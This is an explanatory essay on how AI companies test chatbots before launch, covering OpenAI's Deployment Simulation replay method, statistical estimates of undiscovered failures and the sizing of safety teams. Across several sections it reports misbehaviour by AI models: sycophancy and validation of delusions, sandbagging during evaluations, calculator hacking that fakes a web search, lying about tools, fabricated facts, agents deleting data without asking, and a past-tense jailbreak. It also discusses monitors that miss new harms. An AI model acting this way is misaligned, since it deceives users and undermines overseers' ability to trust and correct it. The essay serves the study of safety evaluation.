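A basic test could have been small. If a model flatters the user in 1 of every 10 conversations that invite it, 29 independent conversations give a 95% chance of seeing flattery at least once. OpenAI would have needed more conversations to show that HH was worse than GG. It would also have had to decide how much flattery to allow, and a strict limit might have ruled out GG as well.

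The way ChatGPT fed some users' delusions is harder to classify. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the March emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". But years before, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it had sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Both may be right, because staff could have foreseen that vulnerable people would come to depend on a chatbot without foreseeing that it would convince an accountant he was living in a simulation. Even so, a general warning from 2020 could have led to tests of how the model treats vulnerable people.

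### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI said it would let personality problems block a launch. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had already said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities.

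There is fairly good evidence that the models improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. An MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, although it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

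OpenAI also started to measure harms that it had not been looking for. Its investigators had searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. After GPT-5's release, the safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, but they give the company a baseline for comparing later models.

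The wider range of tests in OpenAI's later system cards also fits the promises. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing in November 2025, don't report that a bad personality result had stopped any launch. They report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had strengthened its safety work, but the people making launch decisions were still under pressure to increase daily use, the measure that had favoured HH.

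### Bing Chat and long conversations

A company can test for the right harm and still miss it because its test conversations are too short. In February 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the new chatbot made threatening comments, and it told a columnist for The New York Times that it loved him. A tester who asked one question at a time, as people normally do with a search engine, would probably have seen neither.

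A company that tests longer conversations can run fewer of them. With a budget of 300,000 exchanges, it can run 300,000 single-question tests or 10,000 conversations of 30 exchanges each. If the short tests are all clean, the rule of three puts the harm rate in short conversations below 1 in 100,000. If the long ones are all clean, the bound for long conversations is only about 1 in 3,300. The short tests give a tighter bound, but they can't detect a fault that appears only after the twentieth exchange.

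After Bing Chat, any company with a chatbot had reason to treat breakdown in long conversations as a known harm. Two and a half years later, in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could still "degrade" in long conversations, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found that GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made meaningful improvements.

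### The evaluation gap

The second International AI Safety Report calls the mismatch between test results and behaviour in real use the "evaluation gap". Bengio and colleagues attribute it partly to tests that don't measure what they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't help it in practice. In experiments, models have also performed worse during evaluations than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. These faults can mislead a company even about harms it tests for regularly.

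A sound test may also fail to predict what happens in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, validating false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a separate study of more than 300,000 real interactions, medical models with strong benchmark results sometimes gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

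The researchers found the warm models' errors in an experiment, so a company that thought to look for them could find them before a launch. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Bengio and colleagues draw from it, that some harms surface only in deployment. A similar problem occurred with GPT-4o, where a change meant to please users made the model less reliable but barely affected its standard scores.

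Testing misses some failures because people use a general-purpose model in more ways than testers can list. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, asking how people once did something.

To find harms that are not on their lists, companies can consult specialists and affected groups, pay outsiders who report faults, imagine step by step how someone might come to harm, or ask red-teamers to explore freely. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. The results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model has access to tools. Ten testers with similar backgrounds and the same instructions may therefore find little more than five would.

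A search for unknown harms can also start with an unexpected observation. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers thanked it more often, and at the end some told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". The voice made no difference, although the researchers had suspected it would. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The result still gave OpenAI a more specific problem to investigate, though a company could not repeat a month-long study for every update.

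### How much remains undiscovered

A search has no natural end, because there is always another conversation to try. There is, however, a way to estimate how much it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet seen. For product testing, the species are kinds of failure. If *n* is the number of failures seen so far and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then:

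chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n

Suppose that testers hold 10,000 conversations and see 200 failures of 40 kinds, and that 18 of those kinds occur only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 18/200, or 9%. The chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure is about 18/10,000, or 0.18%. If users behaved exactly like the testers, a billion conversations would include about 1.8 million with a kind of failure the testers had never seen.

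We can see why the formula works by imagining that one of the 200 recorded failures had not yet been found. It would be new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 18 of the 200 failures.

The algebra gives almost the same answer. If a kind makes up a share pᵢ of failures, the probability that none of n failures is of that kind is (1 − pᵢ)^n. The expected chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n over all kinds, while the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). The exponents differ by one, and the gap between the two sums is never more than 1/n.

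A single sample can still mislead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error that holds no matter how common or rare each kind of failure is. With 95% confidence, the estimate from 200 failures is within 36 percentage points of the truth, a margin that is almost useless when the estimate is 9%. With 10,000 failures, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Typical errors are smaller than this worst case, but a team shouldn't put much trust in an estimate from a few dozen failures.

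A team that recalculates the estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough may also stop too early, on a day when the estimate happens to be low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule that allows for this. The team chooses a limit for the chance of a new kind of failure, then keeps a running score of the evidence that the true chance is below it. The score rises a little after each test session that finds nothing new and falls after each one that finds a new kind of failure. Once the score is high enough, the team can stop, with at most a 5% chance that it has stopped too early.

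Li and colleagues tried the rule on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, an average of fewer than two per kind. The rule needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 1 in 10 further sessions would show a new kind of failure, which is a very loose standard for a product with a billion conversations a week. They also tried a version in which a cheaper, less reliable grader labels most of the sessions. This version needed trusted labels for an average of only 896 sessions, but it went through an average of 8,943 sessions in all.

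The estimate also depends on what counts as one kind of failure. HH flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could count as one kind or three. A company can lower its estimate by merging categories, because that leaves fewer kinds seen only once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used a related measure on data from wearable sensors and hospital admissions. With finely divided categories, about 95% of real use fell into situations that appeared fewer than five times in the data. The share was smaller with coarser categories.

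The estimate doesn't account for severity, so a new kind of awkward phrasing counts as much as a new way of encouraging suicide. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by its consequences, but a company can't weight a harm it hasn't imagined.

### When testers do not behave like users

The Good–Turing estimate is the chance that the same testers, working in the same way, would next find a new kind of failure. If they never test conversations with a lonely user late at night, the estimate can reach zero even though they know nothing about how the model handles such conversations.

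Testers usually try to reproduce any fault they find, which is good practice but can also distort the estimate. If the testers in the example reproduced each of the 18 kinds they had seen once, no kind would have a count of one, and the estimate would fall from 9% to zero even though they had learned nothing about what they had missed. To avoid this, a team has to leave these repeats out of the count.

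Software engineers disagree about how well statistics can estimate the number of flaws that testing has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied methods from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program fail. The estimates grew more accurate as the fuzzer ran, even though it changed its search in response to what it found. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that such statistics do not work for security flaws, because the samples are not independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. The disagreement is partly about what to count. A program can automatically identify which path an input takes through the code, but people have to decide whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Chatbot failures require a similar judgment and are often harder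 to sort than crashes.

Li and colleagues show how to correct for a difference between testers and users if the team knows how large it is. Each kind of failure seen only once in testing is weighted by how many times more common its type of conversation is in real use than in the tests. Suppose personal advice makes up 20% of use but only 2% of the test conversations, and 6 of the 18 kinds of failure seen once came from personal advice. Each of those 6 then counts ten times, and each of the other 12 counts about 0.8 times. The estimated chance that a user's next conversation will contain a new kind of failure rises from 0.18% to about 0.70%, or from 1.8 million to 7 million conversations in a billion.

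The correction fails if the tests contain no personal advice, because there are no results to give more weight. It also adjusts only for differences that someone has measured. A tester who plays a lonely user for ten minutes can raise the right topic, but lacks the months of earlier conversations in the chatbot's memory and the habit of coming back every night. A company has to look at real use to learn how common such conversations are and what people say in them.

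## Replaying real conversations through a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for testing new models using real ChatGPT conversations. It takes conversations people had with an existing model and has an unreleased model write the next reply. A large enough sample will include lonely people writing late at night, so testers don't have to imagine how they talk.

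### The procedure

Suppose people now use model Y and the company is considering model X. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The company picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it, including Y's reply.
2. X writes a new reply to each message.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
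4. Staff add any important new kinds to the list and fix the grader's instructions for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast for X.
5. After the launch, the company runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the results with the forecasts.

If the graders flag 20 of 200,000 replies for encouraging emotional dependence, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If the rate after launch is 30 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of three. A team can't check a score on a set of difficult prompts this way.

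Models also seem to treat the replayed conversations as real. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as of real conversations. In their hidden reasoning, models sometimes consider who is checking their work and what the checker wants. A monitor found such reasoning in 0.08% of replayed conversations and 0.12% of real ones, but in 0.8% to 76% of cases in the traditional tests.

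With more computing power, a team can generate more replies and cover more behaviour without writing new prompts. But a person or an automated system still has to recognise the harm, and the harm has to be common enough to appear in the sample. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

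### The test on GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations dating from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers could forecast three of the four launches, because each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

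The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violence, encouragement of emotional dependence and replies that reinforce delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. General flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, was not a separate category.

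The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to launch.

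The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. One used the difficult prompts that OpenAI already relies on for its system cards. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A launch team may mainly want to know whether a harm will become more or less common. The difficult prompts cover nine of the content categories, so the three launches gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the scores gave no direction.

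In the other 14 comparisons, where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance. Small changes matter less, but a company doesn't know before launch which changes will be small.

The forecasts were often close to the actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times as large. The table shows 8 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

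| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
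| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the real rate had more than tripled. The forecast for emotional dependence was close to the old rate, but the real rate was three times as high, which is worrying. In a billion replies, that means 321,000 cases instead of 106,000. The forecasts were too low for 8 of the 11 kinds of harmful content.

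Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat the assumption that nothing changes, and it did not. To compare the two, they scored each forecast rate *p* against the *K* flagged replies found among *N* real ones:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. Deployment Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. A method with no real advantage would do at least this well about 66% of the time. The score gives most weight to common misbehaviour, and Deployment Simulation's large gain in forecasting lies about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss in forecasting fabricated facts.

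The comparison with the difficult prompts is also weaker than it looks. The simulation forecast rates better in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made their method look worse. With the forecasts made before the launch, the p-value was 0.13.

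Assuming no change works well on average because many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer to the truth than that assumption in only three of the nine categories that changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the 11 that changed more. It can still be worth running, because a company that always assumes no change will never get a warning. But when the simulation forecasts a large increase, the launch team has to work out whether the model has changed or the simulation is wrong.

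### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what its developer wanted. The answer may be correct, but a user who thinks the model looked it up may trust it more than they should.

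OpenAI could not have found this fault by reading old conversations, because GPT-5 had written the replies and did not have the fault. But those conversations contained the kinds of question that triggered it. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer them, the fault appeared in its replies and the automated audit detected it. If OpenAI had run this audit before the launch, staff could have named the fault, written a grader for it and estimated its rate while there was still time to retrain the model.

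This is the best evidence that a program can do some of the open-ended search for unknown harms. But it is only one case, and the researchers already knew about the fault when they ran the audit. It was also an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity.

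Researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They concluded that no new kind was likely to occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases in the sample, and the chance of fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds, each occurring at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. These figures depend on the assumption that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers did not test.

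A related experiment suggests this assumption is optimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates the misbehaviour of coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI deleted known categories from the monitor's instructions to imitate unknown harms. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. A monitor can therefore detect a new problem without any person hearing about it. OpenAI said it was working on ways to pass unusual low-rated cases to reviewers.

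Calculator hacking was hard to forecast even though it was a known problem. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. A launch team relying on the forecast would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared, but it had become three times as common as with GPT-5.2.

### Where the errors come from

Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 to find out why forecasts failed. The model and conversations were the same as in real use, so apart from chance, any difference in the rates had to come from the replay. Such differences accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves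 ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

Conversations in which the model used tools are harder to replay. A web search today returns different pages from the same search last month, and an agent's work may depend on hundreds of such results. A company can't safely connect an unreleased agent to live systems either, because the agent might delete the files that the test is meant to protect. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a third model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

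OpenAI has used this version for later models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and got about half as many serious flags as for Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. These sessions all come from OpenAI's staff, who may use an agent very differently from someone asking a "dot" to do the shopping.

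Another limit is that the new model writes only one reply. That reply may be the fortieth in a conversation, which is better than a single-question test, but the old model wrote the other thirty-nine. If a new model flattered people a little more in every reply, and its users slowly became more certain of a delusion, the replay would show only how it answers people who had been talking to the less flattering old model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several replies. They don't say whether those experiments included the long, intense conversations in which chatbots have done some of their worst harm.

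The sample also leaves out a lot of use: conversations from people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects that matter most to safety testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also excluded multimodal conversations, so these forecasts don't cover harms involving images, such as Grok's sexual images of real people.

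Even in the remaining traffic, rates vary from week to week. Across the categories, the typical variation while one model was in use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments. Williams and colleagues now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

The check after launch can't reveal all the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of the harmful replies in both the replay and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both numbers are half what they should be. Other errors are less consistent. For example, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from GPT-5.5's test conversations had made the grader wrongly flag replies as containing fabricated facts. For dishonest behaviour, the graders also read the model's hidden reasoning to judge what it intended,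 which works only if the reasoning is legible. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

### The next launches

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but called the pipeline experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. By July it had changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI said it would prioritize such comparisons in future.

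The replay had improved by then. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 40% more sexual content that breaks its rules, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It saw no calculator hacking. Its statistical test would flag up to one in ten unchanged categories by chance, so one of these changes may not be real. OpenAI judged that the forecast rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk, and released the model. It also released the family's two smaller models, Terra and Luna, without simulating them.

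### Who has conversations to replay

A company that already has many users has a large advantage. Each launch produces conversations for testing the next model, and the company can check its forecasts against what happens. A company launching its first chatbot can hire good testers and buy computing power, but until it has customers, it has none of their conversations to replay and no real rates to check its forecasts against.

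An established company loses much of this advantage when it launches a new kind of product. Conversations from a text chatbot don't show what people will ask of an agent that can spend their money. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. The method is therefore least reliable for new kinds of products, whose harms the company knows least about, and most reliable for routine updates.

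Public conversations can fill part of the gap. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the results with real ChatGPT use.

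The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the main paper's analysis of three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, so a new company with no users could have found that fault.

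Forecasts for individual harms were much less reliable. Sheahan and Carroll had to allow an error of about a factor of 11 in either direction to include 95% of them. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, which include calculator hacking. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they are a poor test of what happens after weeks of daily use. People who agree to publish their chats may also avoid the most sensitive subjects.

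Outside researchers also usually can't read a model's hidden reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Outsiders can still use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer the same 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two rankings were almost identical. However, GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model and some of the replies it judged came from OpenAI models. Both tests may also mostly measure ordinary faults such as poor handling of uncertainty.

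All these error figures come from comparisons with ChatGPT. A homework helper for children or a companion app would attract different people with different problems, and its developer could not tell how far off a WildChat forecast was until the product had users.

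## What a safety team of a given size can cover

A company with no old conversations to replay relies more on its own staff, who may be few. A common argument holds that a small team can't cover a large launch because public use will involve more kinds of harm than the team can list, and each kind takes staff time to find. The team's working hours don't increase with the number of users, so by this reasoning many harms will reach the public before anyone has looked for them.

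No safety team, large or small, can find every harm in advance. If a product has a billion conversations a day, a thousand people who each read 200 of them a day would see one in every 5,000. A company can still decide how many people to add, and how much each person can cover depends on the work they do.

### Ten reviewers and a billion conversations

Suppose that a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, that a certain harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 of them, and that the company has ten reviewers who each read 200 conversations a day. The chatbot then has 10,000 harmful conversations a day. The reviewers read 2,000 conversations a day, so they can expect to see one harmful conversation every 50 days. If they see none in a day, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 1 in 670, by the rule of three.

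A grader can read all billion conversations. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- correct flags: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000
- false alarms: 999,990,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The grader raises about 1,009,000 flags a day, and only 0.9% of them are correct. The company would need more than 5,000 reviewers to read them all.

Most of the flags are wrong because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. If *p* is the harm rate, *d* the share of harmful conversations that the grader detects and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

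pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate f has to be roughly equal to pd, which is 1 in 111,000 here. The grader would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 111.

The grader still helps a great deal. If the reviewers read 2,000 randomly selected flags a day, they will find about 18 real cases, compared with one every 50 days without the grader. In a five-day week they will confirm about 90, enough to estimate the number of correct flags to within about 20%. The estimate would be just as accurate if the product had ten billion conversations a day, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on that of the population. So a company can measure a known harm without adding reviewers as the product grows.

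The number of people harmed grows with the product. If the company wants a person to respond to each case, even a perfect grader would send reviewers 10,000 cases a day, when they can read only 2,000.

The reviewers also can't easily check that the grader detects 90% of harmful conversations. It misses 1,000 a day, scattered among 999 million unflagged ones. To find one, the reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged conversations, which would take 500 days. So they have to test the grader on conversations they already know to be harmful, which come from earlier flags, users' complaints or their own imagination. If the grader can't detect some form of the harm, and nobody has complained about that form, the test will overstate the grader's detection rate.

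A second, slower grader can recheck the flags. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, about 8,100 real cases and 10,000 false alarms remain, so about 45% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes the two graders make different mistakes, but similar models with similar instructions may well make the same ones. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, encourages automated detection in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, but warns that the tools need constant testing and human reviewers to verify and improve their decisions.

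### What another member of staff adds

Somebody has to build and check a test before a grader can read anything from it. Suppose a test takes one person eight weeks to build and four weeks a year to keep up to date, and half of the team's time goes on launches, incidents and other work. Ten people working 46 weeks a year have 230 weeks for tests. They can build about 23 tests in the first year while keeping the finished ones up to date, and they can maintain at most 57. A team of three can build about seven in the first year and maintain at most 17.

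These numbers are invented, and the work a real test takes varies widely. But on any such assumptions, twice as many people can maintain twice as many tests. OpenAI's graders in the Deployment Simulation study covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. The team of three could not maintain that many tests, even if it never looked for anything new.

A very small team may therefore fail first on harms that everyone knows about. eSafety questioned four makers of AI companions (chatbots used for friendship or romance) about their practices from July to September 2025. All four said they considered self-harm material unlawful or harmful, but three of them, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, did not direct users to help when their messages mentioned self-harm. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff and red-teamed only some of their models.

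The argument about team size is mainly about harms that nobody can list in advance, but these companies had not dealt with one of the most obvious harms. A lack of staff may not fully explain this, because showing a helpline number takes much less work than testing how a model treats a suicidal user over several weeks. The companies may also have given safety a low priority.

### The rising cost of finding something new

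Extra people or machines add much less when they search for unknown harms. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this for random software testing (fuzzing), using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines could find the same faults in half the time. But in a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added only about the same number of new faults as the previous doubling.

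Böhme and Falk give an example in which a company uses 100 times as many machines and finds five more critical faults. After it fixes them, another hundredfold increase would find at most about five more. The researchers rescaled the times recorded in smaller experiments instead of running fleets this large. They also assumed that the machines would share their work perfectly, so the number of machines needed in practice would be higher.

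The detection formula explains the pattern. The expected number of kinds of fault found in n inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n over all kinds, where pᵢ is the rate of kind i. A fault that is half as common takes about twice as many inputs to find. Suppose that every halving of the rate spans the same number of kinds, so that as many have a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million. Each doubling of the inputs then reveals the same number of new kinds.

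Suppose that harms from a chatbot follow this pattern, with one new kind appearing each time the number of conversations doubles, and that reviewers' conversations resemble those of real users. Going from 2,000 conversations to a billion takes about 19 doublings, so in one day users would encounter about 19 kinds of harm that ten reviewers would not. The table shows how this number changes with the size of the search.

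| Daily search | Conversations | Kinds that users encounter and the search misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer | 200 | about 22 |
| 10 reviewers | 2,000 | about 19 |
| 20 reviewers | 4,000 | about 18 |
| 100 reviewers | 20,000 | about 16 |
| Automated tests | 1,000,000 | about 10 |

Ten times as many people doing the same search would find only three or four more kinds of harm. The automated tests find more, but only if the grader recognises each new kind. If use doubles, users encounter only one more kind of harm, but each existing kind harms twice as many people.

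The comparison with software has limits. Böhme and Falk's rule applies to a random search that always works the same way and to faults that differ enormously in how often they occur. It fails if all the faults are equally common or only one is left. Li and colleagues' coding sessions suggest that AI failures do include many rare kinds, but these are often harder to sort than crashes.

Skilled people don't search at random, so a small team can gain more from someone with a different background, such as a psychiatrist, than from several more people who work as it already does. How a team organises its search also matters. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a study of people who look for security flaws, teams were more effective when they looked briefly at many targets before studying any in depth.

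Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* includes a cost for each bug as well as the cost of running the machines, because people have to sort, record and fix the bugs.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do some of the work of fixing a harm. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes. After each attempt, they got a score based on three to five benchmarks, and they could see one another's results. A monitor rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used the benchmarks' own data.

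The agents found methods that improved the scores on all ten problems. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, where much of the research took place, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They made proposals for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had one attempt and no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. The agents are cheaper, though. At about $4 an hour each in model fees,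 five agents would cost $960 for 48 hours, excluding the cost of training the models, while one human researcher at $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

However, people had already done much of the hardest work by choosing the ten problems, finding several benchmarks for each and checking that the benchmarks were sound. Each problem needed several because improving a model's score on only one did not generalise. Anthropic first posted the report as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and more accurately describes the problems as "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues write that the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against" when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark.

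The benchmarks also defined the problems narrowly. The sycophancy benchmarks tested whether a model gives up the truth to agree with a user's stated belief. GPT-4o's withdrawn update also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, but a model could do both and still pass these tests. The researchers checked their methods with simulated conversations, but these lasted at most five turns.

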